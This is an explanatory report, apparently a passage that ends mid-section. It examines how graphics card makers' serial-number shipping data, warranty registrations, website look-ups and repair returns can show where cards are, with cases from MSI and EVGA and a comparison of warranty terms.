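# Warranty Registrations, Serial Numbers and Repair Returns as Evidence of Where Graphics Cards Are

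## What graphics card makers learn after a sale

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a computer and carries a GPU, a processor first developed to draw images that also suits the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. The companies that make and sell these cards keep collecting information about them after they leave the factory. These after-sale records consist of shipping data, which show which wholesaler received which cards; warranty registrations from owners; website look-ups by people checking whether a warranty is still running; and repair returns from people whose card has broken.

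Graphics card makers keep records of warranty registrations, serial numbers and repair returns to run a warranty service and police their sales channels. An analyst may want to use these records to find out where cards are, especially where one operator runs many of them. Nobody set the records up for that purpose, and their usefulness for it depends on details such as who entered an address, when, and whose address it was.

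### From the chip designer to the buyer

The Taiwanese computer company MSI builds a version of the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's flagship gaming card. Nvidia designs the GPU but manufactures nothing itself. Foundries such as TSMC produce the silicon wafers, and contractors assemble and test the chips, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. Nvidia then sells the GPU to MSI, which is a board partner, a company that builds and sells graphics cards around another firm's GPU. ASUS, Gigabyte and Zotac are also board partners.

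At this point Nvidia has a record of a sale to another business, and the location in that record can be misleading. In *Segment Information*, a note to the accounts it filed in February 2026, Nvidia splits its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be somewhere else. It estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue it booked to customers headquartered in Taiwan in fiscal year 2026 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. That figure covers data-center products, and Nvidia's internal records are surely more detailed than its public accounts, but the first buyer's country is still a poor guide to where the hardware ends up.

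MSI builds the card and gives it a serial number, which identifies that one card. The GPU and the computer or server that holds the card have their own identifiers, and different companies keep those records. PNY's *How may I find out the manufacturer and model*, a support page for Nvidia's Quadro workstation boards, describes a bar code sticker with an 18-character serial number that starts with "P", and a second string that identifies the model.

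Cards leave the factory in lots, which are batches that the maker produces or ships together and can link by serial number to one distributor. The maker's shipping record therefore contains a set of serial numbers, a date and the name of whoever took delivery.

Which office or company holds a card's after-sale records can depend on how the card was sold. PC Partner, the Singapore-based company behind the Zotac, Inno3D and Manli brands, sells its own brands to more than 70 countries, according to PC Partner's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Some sales go straight from headquarters, and others go through subsidiaries in Hong Kong, Japan, Korea, mainland China and the United States, which import the cards, act as the service center for their region, and sell to distributors and other customers. This helps an analyst because the office that imported a batch may later receive the broken cards from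 it. But PC Partner also builds cards for other companies to sell under their own names. That business brought in HK$2.05 billion in 2025, against HK$10.67 billion for its own brands, or about 16% of its graphics card revenue. The after-sale records for those cards are more likely to be with the company whose name is on the box than with PC Partner.

The regional distributor, a wholesaler, comes next. ELKO Group, a Latvian distributor of computers and consumer electronics, supplies more than 12,000 retailers, local computer manufacturers, system integrators and enterprises in 13 countries of Central and Eastern Europe and the Nordics. When a lot goes to a wholesaler of that size, the maker can use its own shipping data only to narrow the search to a dozen or so countries. The records of which shop or integrator bought from the distributor belong to the distributor.

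The retailer has the best record in the supply chain, with the buyer's name, payment and delivery address, but the card's maker normally never sees it. One exception is the *MSI GeForce RTX 5090 32G VENTUS 3X OC* listing on Nvidia's online marketplace. MSI fulfills those orders itself, and the listing warns buyers that MSI will receive their order data for shipping. MSI therefore has the delivery address before the card leaves the warehouse.

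The card may also go into a finished PC, and the board partner then learns almost nothing more about it. Intel, which sells its own Arc graphics cards, generally leaves any card inside another company's computer to that company's warranty. PNY likewise sends owners of boards that came inside a Dell, HP or Lenovo machine to the computer's maker. If such a card fails, the failure is probably recorded as a computer repair.

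Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* warns investors that people may resell its products, new or used, online or on the unauthorized "gray market", which makes demand hard to forecast. Resale also makes cards hard to find, because the maker has no record of a private resale unless the new owner contacts it. Shipping data still have some use after a resale. MSI has used its serial-number tracking to work out that RTX 5090 cards on sale in China came mainly from overseas retail markets.

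### Who answers for a broken card

Nvidia does not have a master file of warranty records for its graphics cards. According to its *Product Warranties* page, board partners provide the warranty on GeForce cards bought through them, and owners should contact the partner for service. Nvidia directly covers only its own Founders Edition cards. Its *Graphics Cards Warranty Information* directs owners of Nvidia-brand cards to Nvidia Customer Care, which troubleshoots the problem and replaces defective cards. For most of its own products, Nvidia asks owners to try the local distributor or reseller first.

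A search through one company's records can miss a site that would be obvious in the pooled records of several. Suppose an operator has 100 cards in one building, 25 each from MSI, ASUS, Gigabyte and Zotac. No board partner can have more than 25 of them in its files, and each will in practice have far fewer, because most of the cards will not have failed and the operator may not have registered any. If the operator bought finished PCs instead, the four board partners may have only shipping data.

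Warranty terms also determine which country a card belongs to on paper. Most graphics cards carry a regional warranty, which the maker honors only in the country or region of sale. According to MSI's *How to check the status of my warranty?* page, only laptops and handheld PCs get international cover, and MSI offers no cross-region warranty or repair for other products. MSI's *Warranty Policy* for its Malaysian store ties the terms to the place of purchase, which for a cross-border online order is the region where the retailer processes the sale. Gigabyte's *Graphics Card* warranty page describes a "limited local warranty" and refers owners back to where they placed the order. A card bought in Germany and used in Kazakhstan therefore remains a German card for warranty purposes. If it fails, the owner can send it back to Germany, find a local repair shop, or throw it away, and only the first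 option leaves a record with the maker.

Owners register a graphics card by telling the maker that its serial number is theirs, usually through an online account. MSI recommends registering and asks owners to upload the purchase invoice. Without proof of purchase, MSI starts the warranty at the manufacturing date, which it works out from the serial number. Zotac gives European buyers of certain products an extended warranty in selected regions if they register online, and Gigabyte does the same for specific models. Intel does not require registration for warranty service. Owners therefore register mostly when they want something from the maker, and many won't register.

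When a card breaks, the owner asks for a return merchandise authorization (RMA), the approval and case number a company issues for a product coming back for repair, replacement or refund. The procedure at EVGA, which sold Nvidia-based cards, is fairly typical. Under the standard option in EVGA's *RMA Process*, the customer opens an account, registers, gets a support ticket, shows an invoice as the original owner, and ships the product to EVGA after approval. Zotac's *Product Warranty Policy* for the United States also begins with an online request. By the end of such a process, the company has the card's serial number and a person, date and address to go with it.

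The address on a repair return isn't always the owner's. Under an older set of European-style terms from Zotac, claims in the standard warranty period had to go through the seller, who forwarded the defective card. Zotac would then have the shop's address on file, and a shop that forwards many broken cards could be mistaken for a site that runs many cards.

### The four kinds of record

The after-sale records differ in what triggers them, what kind of location they contain, and how outdated that location is by the time an analyst reads it.

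| Record | What triggers it | Location it contains | Age of that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number shipping data | The maker ships a lot | Region of sale, through the distributor or importer that took delivery | Dates from the shipment, before anyone used the card |
| Warranty registration | An owner signs up, sometimes for a longer warranty | Owner's address, or the country on the account | Dates from the registration, unless the owner updates it |
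| Warranty look-up | Someone enters a serial number on the maker's website | At best a rough area from the visitor's internet address, if the maker logs it | Dates from the look-up |
| Repair return (RMA) | An owner or seller sends in a faulty card | Sender's address, which may be a shop's | Dates from the claim |

The more cards a type of record covers, the less current its locations tend to be. Shipping data should exist for practically every card a board partner sells, but it gives only a sales region and is already out of date when the card reaches a shop. A repair return can contain a street address from last week, but only for a card that broke and whose owner made a claim. Registrations fall somewhere between the two, and they can also give the wrong location, because a business may well register its cards to a head office and run them in a warehouse two hundred kilometers away.

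Look-ups differ from the other records because the person who types in the serial number may not own the card. It could equally be a repair shop, or someone thinking of buying the card second-hand who wants to know how much warranty is left. A look-up is therefore decent evidence that somebody was interested in that serial number on that day, but weak evidence of where the card was.

The serial number lets an analyst join the four records. For example, a maker might ship a card to a distributor in Poland in January, receive its registration from Prague in March, and receive the card for repair from Vilnius two years later. All three entries can be correct, because they record the same card on different dates. The repair return gives the best guess at where the card was when it failed, provided that the sender was also the operator. It would be a mistake to put all three kinds of location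 on one map as if they measured the same thing.

### Why anyone looks for concentrations

Most gaming cards sit alone in somebody's PC and interest only their owners. Concentrations, meaning many cards that one operator runs at one site or at a few linked sites, matter more because some proposed AI rules would make the size of such a site reportable. The strictest proposal is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center GPUs, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility and appear in a register with its location, chip types, quantities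 and, where available, serial numbers. The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB. MSI's *GeForce RTX™ 5090 32G SUPRIM SOC* has 32 GB, so 41 of them would exceed the limit if gaming cards count, which is unclear. The draft's definition of AI chips may extend to hardware that people repurpose for AI, but Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommended the memory limit with the high-bandwidth memory of data-center chips in mind, and expected rendering farms with ordinary graphics memory to fall outside it.

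The threshold is so low because a developer could split a large training run over many small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) gave this as one reason to track chips and their supply chain rather than search for secret data centers. Rahman used a simulator to estimate how large such runs could be, assuming sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, home-grade internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and about two years to finish. Two sites with 16 H100s each, at a hardware cost of $1.6 million, would pass 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run. Thirty-four sites with 16 GH200s each (a relative of the H100 with more memory) would reach 10<sup>25</sup> for about $31 million, though the resulting model would be only as good as one from a well-planned central run of roughly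 two-thirds that size. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, so the larger figures are extrapolations. The results are a reason to care about small sites, but all the modeled sites use data-center chips, so they are not evidence that anyone trains large models on RTX 5090s. Rahman counts chip tracking, through an official chip registry with location verification, among the most effective countermeasures. Chips already in use lack the hardware for such checks, so analysts have to rely on other evidence for them, including after-sale records.

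A board partner's files contain addresses that were correct on some past date, and no address for some cards. An analyst using these files has to work out whether they show where cards are now and how many are in the same place.

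## Tracing a serial number to a region and distributor

To trace a graphics card, an analyst finds the serial number on the card, on its box or in software, decodes the manufacturing date, and matches the number to a shipment in the maker's shipping data. The analyst can then see which distributor took delivery and in which region it may sell. Anyone with a clear photograph of a label can try to find and decode the number, but matching it to a shipment requires the maker's help, or at least a public website where the maker checks numbers against its records.

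### Finding the number

Every brand puts the serial number on a sticker on the card. According to SlashGear's *How To Find Your GPU's Serial Number*, ASUS, EVGA, MSI, Zotac, PowerColor and Nvidia use the backplate, the flat cover on the back of the card, while Gigabyte and Sapphire use either the backplate or the circuit board near the connector. Somebody usually has to switch off the computer and remove the card to read the sticker. An operator with a hundred cards running has little reason to do that until one fails, so photographs of stickers mostly come from people selling, buying or repairing a card.

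The serial number is also on the box, which has the only visible copy when a card is sealed in a shop or on a pallet. MSI publishes pictures showing where to find the number on both the card and the box. Copying errors are common with numbers this long. MSI's *Check your Warranty Information* page warns users not to confuse 0 with O or 1 with l, and an analyst working from a blurry photograph should try the alternatives before concluding that a number is missing from the records.

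### Identifiers that software can read

Administrators can read a data-center GPU's serial number without opening the server. Nvidia's driver includes a command-line program, nvidia-smi, that can print the serial numbers of all the GPUs in a server with a single command. According to Nvidia's documentation, these are the same numbers printed on the boards. Nvidia (2023) also describes reading them without the operating system, through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Dell, HPE and Lenovo show GPU serial numbers there, although some servers lack such a controller and some controllers can't list the number. Newer controllers may also show the GPU's production date, so administrators don't have to decode it from the serial number.

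Serial numbers are harder to read through software on GeForce cards. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, users compared output from nvidia-smi. A Tesla data-center card and a Quadro workstation card both returned a serial number, but one user who searched output posted online found only "N/A" for GeForce boards. This survey was informal, and board partners may have their own software that reads more. Still, an analyst with remote access to gaming cards will probably not get their serial numbers.

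Software can identify the board partner by reading the card's subsystem vendor ID, a four-character code for the company that built or branded it. AMD's published list for owners of its cards gives 1462 for MSI, 1043 for ASUS and 1458 for Gigabyte. The codes belong to the companies, so they are the same on cards with Nvidia GPUs. A code for Dell (1028), HP (103C) or Lenovo (17AA) suggests that the card came inside a finished computer, in which case the computer maker's records are the ones to search.

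An analyst who confuses these identifiers will search the wrong database.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Use in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | The card; matches the printed label | Finding the card in the maker's shipping data |
| GPU UUID | The GPU; matches no label on the board | Recognizing the same GPU when it turns up again |
| Chassis serial number | The enclosure that holds the GPU | Grouping GPUs in one enclosure, and searching the server maker's records |
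| Subsystem vendor ID | The company that built or branded the card | Choosing whose records to search |

The UUID is the identifier most likely to be available for a GeForce card. To trace a card by its UUID, the analyst would need a table from Nvidia or the board partner that links UUIDs to the numbers on the stickers. Otherwise someone has to read the stickers in person.

### Decoding the manufacturing date

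According to Gigabyte's *Warranty* page, the company counts the warranty from the date in the serial number when an owner has no valid proof of purchase. MSI does the same. Neither company explains how to read the date code where it describes this policy.

The most complete explanation of any brand's serial numbers comes from EVGA's forum. In *Decoding EVGA Serial number*, ssateneth (2019) asked what the 16 digits on EVGA graphics cards meant, and a moderator explained them. The first two digits are the year of manufacture, the third is the product type (1 for a graphics card), the fourth and fifth are the factory, and the sixth is the length of the warranty. The next four are part number digits, the eleventh is the region of sale, and the last five are a sequence number.

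If that is right, anyone who can read an EVGA sticker can work out the region of sale without EVGA's database. But EVGA staff said the breakdown was close but not exact, that product lines differ, and that cards from the repair process have a slightly different sequence. ssateneth had thought the supposed region digit showed whether a card was retail (0 or 8) or refurbished (9). Another owner later reported a zero in the warranty position on a card with a three-year warranty. The year is probably safe to use, though a refurbished card may show the year it was refurbished. The region digit needs confirmation from EVGA. An EVGA staff member also deleted the sample serial numbers from the thread because publishing them could cause problems for the company.

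The best evidence for how to read ASUS serial numbers comes from a motherboard recall. ASUS (2021) warned owners of Maximus Z690 Hero boards made in 2021 with serial numbers beginning MA, MB or MC. The US product safety regulator, CPSC, listed the same prefixes in *ASUS Computer International Recalls ASUS ROG Maximus Z690 Hero Motherboards* (2022) and said they indicate manufacture in 2021. The M presumably stands for the year. The second letter looks like the month, with A, B and C standing for October, November and December, which fits the boards' sale in shops from October to December 2021. ASUS did not confirm this reading in its notice, so an analyst should test it on ASUS graphics cards with known purchase dates before relying on it.

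Gigabyte's pattern appears in a 2021 exchange program for power supplies, which covered units of one model numbered from SN20343G031011 to SN20513G022635 and units of another from SN20243G001301 to SN20453G025430. The four digits after "SN" look like a year and a week, which would put the first range between weeks 34 and 51 of 2020. The last six digits are lower at the end of that range than at the start, so they can't be a single counter. Applying this pattern to graphics cards is again an inference from another kind of product. The program also used serial numbers to identify lots. Gigabyte had changed a protection setting, and it told owners which units had the old setting by giving the first and last serial numbers.

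Parts in finished computers may also have the computer maker's label. Dell labels some parts with a 20-character code that includes where the part was made, its part number and the date, with one character each for year, month and day. In Dell's example, the date code 817 on a motherboard means January 7, 2008. The year character repeats every decade, but the part's model will normally identify the decade.

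Where no key exists, an analyst can try to build one from cards whose purchase dates are known. *Is my GTX 1050 Ti UEFI ready?* (dawciobiel, 2021) gives the full serial number of an MSI card, which contains the digits 1701. These could mean January 2017, a few months after the GTX 1050 Ti went on sale. One number proves very little, but with fifty numbers and their receipts, the analyst could check that no card's supposed manufacturing date falls after its sale.

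The date rules out any earlier shipment of the card and exposes some copying errors, but it does not show where the card went.

### Matching the number to a shipment

Only the maker, or someone with its shipping data, can properly trace a serial number to a distributor and region. A clerk looks up the serial number, or the lot whose range includes it, to find which distributor took delivery, then infers the region of sale from that distributor's territory. If the maker recorded only the lot and a warehouse split a pallet between two distributors, the lookup could give the wrong distributor for half the cards.

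Before buying an MSI product, shoppers in Bangladesh can enter the serial number from its outer packaging on MSI's *Official Product Serial Number Validation* page to check whether MSI's authorized partners officially imported it into the country. MSI must therefore have import records by serial number for at least that market.

MSI checks the number against the regional import records it has available, and does not promise that these are complete or up to date at the time of the query. It warns that a valid number does not guarantee a new or untampered product, and that the check won't catch every counterfeit or relabeled box. MSI also disclaims responsibility for serial numbers replaced or units swapped after the goods left its control. It makes its final warranty decision only after seeing the invoice and inspecting the product.

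A negative result could therefore mean a parallel import (a genuine card brought in outside MSI's authorized channels), a late database update or a typing mistake. A positive result is more informative, but it concerns only the number on the box. The lookup would not work for a census, because MSI forbids automated and bulk queries and treats its import and distribution data as trade secrets.

Other makers may need more than the serial number. Zotac's *How to check a product's warranty status?* page lists the purchase date, invoice and country of purchase among what its staff must consider, and sends owners to a regional office. Zotac may well be able to find the country from its shipping data, but its warranty staff evidently don't rely on that data.

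An outsider can sometimes identify a card's region without a database. Tom's Hardware's *Korean retail RTX 5090 spotted for sale in China* describes a Zotac card listed on a Chinese online marketplace that a Korean hardware enthusiast recognized as stock for the Korean market. Photographs of the box can be worth keeping for this reason, even when the serial number is illegible.

### MSI's statement on RTX 5090 cards in China

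In October 2025 a Reddit user posted a photograph of pallets of MSI RTX 5090 cards, apparently on a street in China. US export controls bar sales of that card to China. heise online's *MSI: Pallets of GeForce RTX 5090 in China* reports that there were five pallets in original packaging and that MSI did not deny the picture's authenticity. Tom's Hardware, in *MSI fervently denies RTX 5090 sales in China*, put the number of cards in the hundreds but could not determine where in the country they were.

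MSI (2025) responded on October 15 that it had never officially sold or distributed the RTX 5090 in China, where it offered only the RTX 5090 D and D V2, versions designed to meet local regulatory requirements. It sold the full card only in the Americas, Europe and some Asia-Pacific markets. MSI said that its global serial-number tracking showed the cards "mainly originate from overseas retail markets", and that unauthorized distributors or resellers had imported them. It also refused to provide warranty service for the cards in China.

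MSI did not sell the full RTX 5090 in China, so the model name alone showed that the cards were outside its official channels. Serial numbers were needed only to trace where the cards had come from. MSI did not disclose how many numbers it had checked, how it got them, which countries they led to or which sellers were involved. The word "mainly" implies only that MSI had traced more than one number and that some led elsewhere.

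How MSI got the serial numbers matters most, because each method produces a different sample. MSI could have read labels in photographs, bought cards in China, or used numbers that people in China had entered on its website. Website queries would over-represent individual owners who hoped for a warranty, and might include none of the cards on those pallets. It is also unclear whether MSI was describing the cards in the picture or RTX 5090s in China generally.

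"Retail markets" is also ambiguous. The Tom's Hardware article on the Korean card mentions shoppers who had flown from China to buy RTX 5090s in Taiwan, and reports of Chinese buyers in the crowd at a Tokyo store. Some cards surely traveled that way, but five pallets in original packaging are a lot to buy over the counter. It seems at least as plausible that a distributor or large retailer diverted the stock before it reached the shelves. MSI's shipping data would look the same either way, because they end with the authorized customer. MSI also had an obvious interest in placing the leak outside its own supply chain. The statement is decent evidence that MSI can trace serial numbers to a market, but weak evidence of how those pallets reached China.

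The list of models that a maker may sell in a country can also change. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough, says China*, reported that Chinese customs told card makers and logistics companies in May 2026 that it would not approve imports of the RTX 5090 D V2. That model's name therefore no longer shows whether a card entered officially, and the manufacturing date becomes useful. If the block has stayed in place, a D V2 made in July 2026 and found in Shanghai reached the city despite it.

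### The stolen EVGA cards

On October 29, 2021, thieves took a shipment of EVGA RTX 30-series cards from a truck traveling from San Francisco to the company's distribution center in Southern California. *Notice of Stolen EVGA GeForce RTX 30-Series Graphics Cards* (EVGA_JacobF, 2021), posted from product manager Jacob Freeman's forum account, announced the theft four days later and gave retail prices from $329.99 to $1,959.99 per card. EVGA did not say how many cards were missing (Morris, 2021, *Thieves steal truckload of hard-to-find Nvidia graphics cards*).

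EVGA flagged the stolen cards' serial numbers and would not register the cards or honor warranty claims on them. It told worried buyers to enter their number on its warranty page. Several forum members asked EVGA to publish the whole list so that people could check before they paid. EVGA_Lee (2021), a staff member, explained in the same thread that a transferable EVGA warranty starts on the day the product ships from one of the company's stores. A card stolen before any sale therefore has no warranty period. Its record also lists no distributor, because its last authorized movement was between two of EVGA's own locations.

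One forum member guessed that the cards had gone to a cryptocurrency mine. Another replied that nobody would find out until the miner sold them and a second-hand buyer asked for warranty service. This limits any search for concentrations of cards, because an operator who runs stolen cards and never contacts the maker leaves no new record.

Some graphics cards from a stolen EVGA shipment surfaced in Vietnam in January 2022. According to Digital Trends' *Stolen EVGA graphics cards have been sold by Vietnamese retailer*, a customer bought an RTX 3080 Ti from Nguyen Cong Computer, a well-known retailer that had just advertised a large sale of EVGA cards with a one-month warranty. When he tried to register the card on EVGA's website, he got a message that its serial number was from the stolen shipment. Tom's Hardware's *EVGA's Stolen GPU Haul Turns Up in Vietnam* places the purchase at the store's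 Ho Chi Minh City branch, and PC Gamer's *GPUs stolen in California truck heist turn up in Vietnam retailer* reports that one buyer had two RTX 3080 Ti cards and got the same result for both.

The retailer apologized, said it had not known the cards were stolen, and named its supplier as "Hoang Minh". It offered full refunds, and the wholesaler recalled the shipment, according to Notebookcheck's *A stolen truckload of EVGA GeForce RTX 30 GPUs turns up*. How the cards got from a truck in California to a wholesaler in Vietnam remained unclear.

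The public evidence consists of a few customers' serial numbers, which are enough to show that those cards were in the stolen shipment and had reached a Vietnamese shop. They don't show that the rest of the truckload went to Vietnam, as several headlines reported, or that the rest of the shop's EVGA stock came from the truck, which someone could only have established by checking every box.

In both the EVGA and MSI cases, the maker knew a card's last authorized shipment but learned its current location only when someone there reported the serial number or looked it up. EVGA's records, for example, stopped at California until a customer in Vietnam sought a warranty.

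### Look-ups as location records

A warranty look-up can leave a record even if the person never registers or files a claim. On its Bangladesh page, MSI says it may log all access records, monitor how often a visitor makes queries, and identify visitors' devices by their technical characteristics. Such a log could include the serial number, the time and the visitor's internet address. MSI also reserves the right to pass information to the authorities when it suspects unlawful behavior. Gigabyte lets people check a warranty without an account, so the internet address may be the only clue to who made the look-up.

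An internet address can give the wrong location. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, can make a visitor in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, and a company may send all its traffic through its head office. The maker may also delete its logs after a few months, so an analyst who wants them should ask early.

A single look-up is rarely useful evidence, but a group can be. For example, one connection might check thirty serial numbers in an afternoon when the shipping data place all thirty cards on another continent. Whoever is checking probably has the cards, their boxes or a list of the numbers. An operator checking which cards are still under warranty would produce the same entries as a reseller pricing used stock. Repeat visits help a little to tell them apart, because a reseller's numbers should change as stock comes and goes, while an operator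 would keep checking the same ones.

Analysts can also contaminate the log. If someone in Berlin finds a serial number in a photograph and enters it on the maker's website, that creates a record associating the card with Berlin. Dozens of people may do the same after a picture goes viral. Analysts who look up numbers this way should keep a list of what they entered and when, and have the maker remove those entries before anyone maps the rest.

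### One card from label to look-up

Suppose Halden, an invented board partner, makes an RTX 5090, and one of these cards appears in a classified advertisement in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The advertisement includes a photograph of the label. Halden and its distributor have agreed to help the analyst.

| Step | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Find the number | Photograph in the advertisement | HD-2537-E-004812; the zeros could be the letter O, but Halden uses only digits there |
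| Decode the date | Halden's own key | Made in week 37 of 2025 (September 8–14), for sale in Europe |
| Match the shipment | Halden's shipping data | Part of a lot of 300 cards, 004601 to 004900, that left the factory on September 22 |
| Name the distributor and region | Halden's shipping data | A wholesaler in Rotterdam that may sell in Germany and the Benelux countries |
| Find the shop | The wholesaler's sales records | One of 40 cards that went to an online shop in Cologne on October 6 |
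| Search the look-up log | Halden's website | One query from Cologne on November 3; on March 12, 2026, a query from Almaty, along with 11 other numbers from the same 40 cards, all within 20 minutes |

The analyst knows when Halden made the card, who took delivery of it and which shop stocked it. In March 2026, someone whose internet connection appears to be in Almaty had its serial number. The advertisement makes it likely that the card is there too, although sellers sometimes use other people's photographs. The other 11 serial numbers are evidence that one buyer took at least 12 cards from the Cologne shop, because 12 cards resold separately second-hand would be unlikely to all come from the same 40.

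The analyst doesn't know whether the other 11 cards are in Almaty, or whether anyone is running them. The log fits a reseller with a dozen cards to sell at least as well as it fits an operator, especially as one of the cards is up for sale. Without Halden's help, the analyst would have had only the serial number, the advertisement and perhaps a guess at the manufacturing date.

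## What warranty and registration terms leave out of the records

Warranty terms affect which owners register their cards or make claims. Owners have little reason to contact the maker if their use of a card voids its warranty, and several makers exclude from coverage the uses that put many cards in one room.

The table compares the terms of five companies that sell Nvidia-based cards with those of XFX, which makes cards with AMD GPUs. The Nvidia row applies only to Nvidia's Founders Edition cards. The ASUS row is based on the *Warranty Card*, a leaflet that comes with ASUS graphics cards.

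| Brand | Region limit | Who may claim | Registration | Proof of purchase | Excluded uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | None in the GeForce terms | Original retail buyer | Not mentioned | Not specified; cover runs from the purchase date | Data centers and commercial GPU clusters |
| MSI | Region of purchase | No first-owner rule in the general policy | Optional | Invoice, or else cover runs from the manufacturing date | None by type of use |
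| Gigabyte | Local warranty, through the place of purchase | Buyers of new cards from authorized sellers | Optional; earns longer cover on some models | Dated receipt from an authorized dealer, or else the manufacturing date | Anything except desktop PCs |
| Zotac (US) | New cards from authorized US resellers | Original buyer | Not mentioned | Original receipt | Cryptocurrency mining |
| Zotac (Europe) | Terms vary by region | Buyers of new cards; original buyer only for extended cover | Within 30 days, for two extra years | Invoice, or else the production date | Cryptocurrency mining |
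| ASUS | Country of purchase | Buyer of a new card | No deadline; the owner keeps a form | Invoice, or else the manufacturing date | Damage from cryptocurrency mining |
| XFX (US and Canada) | Cards bought in the US or Canada | Original buyer, for recent models | Necessary before opening a support ticket | Dated original invoice | Business, server and cluster use, under the household warranty |

### Uses that void the warranty

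Nvidia voids the warranty on its own GeForce cards for "datacenter use and/or GPU cluster commercial deployments". It last updated these terms in July 2016, but its list of eligible products now runs up to the RTX 5090 Founders Edition. The terms for the DGX Spark, a compact AI computer, have a similar clause, but it covers only "large-scale" data centers and commercial clusters because Nvidia sells the machine as a small server. The terms for Nvidia's RTX PRO workstation cards have no such clause, so a firm with a rack of them can claim openly for three years. That firm would probably have far more entries in Nvidia's repair files than a firm with the same number of RTX 5090 Founders Edition cards, which can't claim openly, even if both firms' cards broke equally often.

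Gigabyte's European and Australian warranties use identical wording, which restricts its cards to desktop PCs and lists blockchain computing and cryptocurrency mining as uses that void the warranty. Cards in its "Mining Series" are exempt from the desktop rule but don't get the three-year warranty. The rule depends on the type of computer and doesn't limit the number of machines, so someone who runs a hundred ordinary tower PCs in a warehouse, with one card in each, could argue that every card complies. Gigabyte's records may therefore include large groups of cards in one place, but cards in rack servers are much more likely to be missing from them. Under Nvidia's terms, the warehouse of tower PCs would probably count as a commercial cluster too.

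XFX has the longest list of exclusions. Its household warranty doesn't cover business use, mining, rendering farms, computer clusters, servers or "folding" (donating computing time to protein research). But in the US and Canada, XFX offers a separate commercial warranty for most of these uses. It lasts three to twelve months, depending on the purchase agreement, compared with two or three years for most recent household cards. Commercial owners must also register a card before they can open a support ticket. XFX may therefore have registrations from owners of North American clusters who would never contact another brand, although they have much less reason to stay in touch after the first year.

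Zotac and ASUS both restrict warranty cover for cryptocurrency mining. In the US, Zotac can refuse any card used for mining unless it designed the card for that purpose, whereas ASUS excludes only damage caused by mining. Neither company mentions AI, so an operator who trains or runs AI models on these cards has a reasonable case for a claim. The operator could still breach another condition. In Europe, Zotac's warranty lapses if someone removes or replaces the GPU fan, which anyone who converts gaming cards to water cooling or squeezes them into a server is likely to do.

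MSI's general policy does not exclude any type of use, so operators with MSI cards can get repairs most easily. These differences in warranty terms distort the mix of brands in pooled claims. Suppose a server room contains 50 Gigabyte cards and 50 MSI cards that fail at the same rate. Nearly all the claims might be for MSI cards, and an analyst who assumed that the claims reflected the cards in use would miss the Gigabyte half of the room.

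A void warranty doesn't stop every claim, because the maker has to find out how the owner used the card before it can refuse. A dead card probably shows few signs of whether it spent two years in a gaming PC or a server rack. An operator could have employees send in broken cards from their homes, one at a time, and describe them as gaming cards. The serial numbers would be genuine, but the addresses would look like those of unrelated gamers. It is hard to say how common this is, but an analyst should at least check whether claims for cards from one lot keep coming from the same commuter belt.

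### Imported and second-hand cards

Regional limits keep many parallel imports out of local service centers. ASUS warns that service in some countries may require proof of proper importation. Zotac will not ship a card from its US repair center to an address abroad, so an owner in another country needs someone in the United States to receive it. Zotac would then have that person's address on file for the card. If a freight forwarder handles returns for several foreign operators, its warehouse could look like a large American site.

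A refused claim can be a better lead than a successful one, because it may combine a serial number from one region with an address in another. How much the maker records depends on when it refuses. In Australia and New Zealand, ASUS reserves the right to check the warranty after the card arrives. Under its general terms, an owner who declines a paid repair gets the card back, so even a refusal should leave ASUS with a serial number, a return address and a technician's findings. XFX makes owners register before they open a ticket, so it also has some data before it decides. If a local MSI office refuses a claim by phone, there may be no record. An ordinary list of completed repairs could easily omit rejected and abandoned requests, so analysts should ask makers for those too.

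Warranties limited to the first owner also leave second-hand cards out of the records. Nvidia, Zotac and XFX refuse warranty service to people who bought a recent card used, at least in the US. AMD's *Radeon RX 7000 Series Warranty Card* gives the original purchaser of an AMD-brand card two years of cover and leaves other companies' boards to those companies. XFX used to let second owners of some old GeForce models take over the warranty if they registered within 90 days of buying the card, which gave XFX a dated record of the change of ownership. It doesn't allow this for its recent Radeon cards.

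Not all warranty terms exclude later owners. Nvidia's terms for the DGX Spark transfer the warranty automatically to later owners in South Korea, but void it on transfer in most other places, so a second-hand machine in Seoul is more likely to appear in Nvidia's records than one in London. MSI's *Attention*, a general warranty policy on its Brazilian site, sets the term for graphics cards at 36 months from manufacture and includes no first-owner rule, so a later owner may well get service there. MSI also states in the policy that "All serial numbers are recorded and tracked for warranty purposes". In the policy's key to the date code, the 1401 in a sample graphics card number stands for January 2014, which supports reading the 1701 in the GTX 1050 Ti's serial number as January 2017.

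Second-hand sales also leave misleading entries, because the first owner's registration can stay on file after the card is sold. If someone builds a site from 200 used cards, the makers' records may list 200 previous owners in 200 different towns. A mining company that registered its cards in 2021 and sold them a year later could still appear to have a large number of cards in one place. Leased cards may also be recorded at the wrong address. The warranty terms of MSI's Malaysian store exclude products that a third party leased or loaned, so an operator with leased cards may have to leave any claim to the leasing company, which would presumably give its own address.

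### What a registration contains

The form on ASUS's *Warranty Card* asks for the owner's name, telephone number, address and e-mail, the purchase date, the serial number, and the dealer's name, telephone number and address. The completed card would be a very good record for an analyst, but ASUS tells owners to store it somewhere safe and may ask for it before accepting a repair. Until then, ASUS has none of this information unless the owner also registers online.

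An online registration is often shorter but includes a document. PNY asks for product details, the serial number and proof of purchase. Gigabyte's *Terms and Conditions* require owners to upload a receipt from an authorized dealer that shows the date, product and price. Gigabyte doesn't accept credit card statements, photographs of the product or receipts from online auctions.

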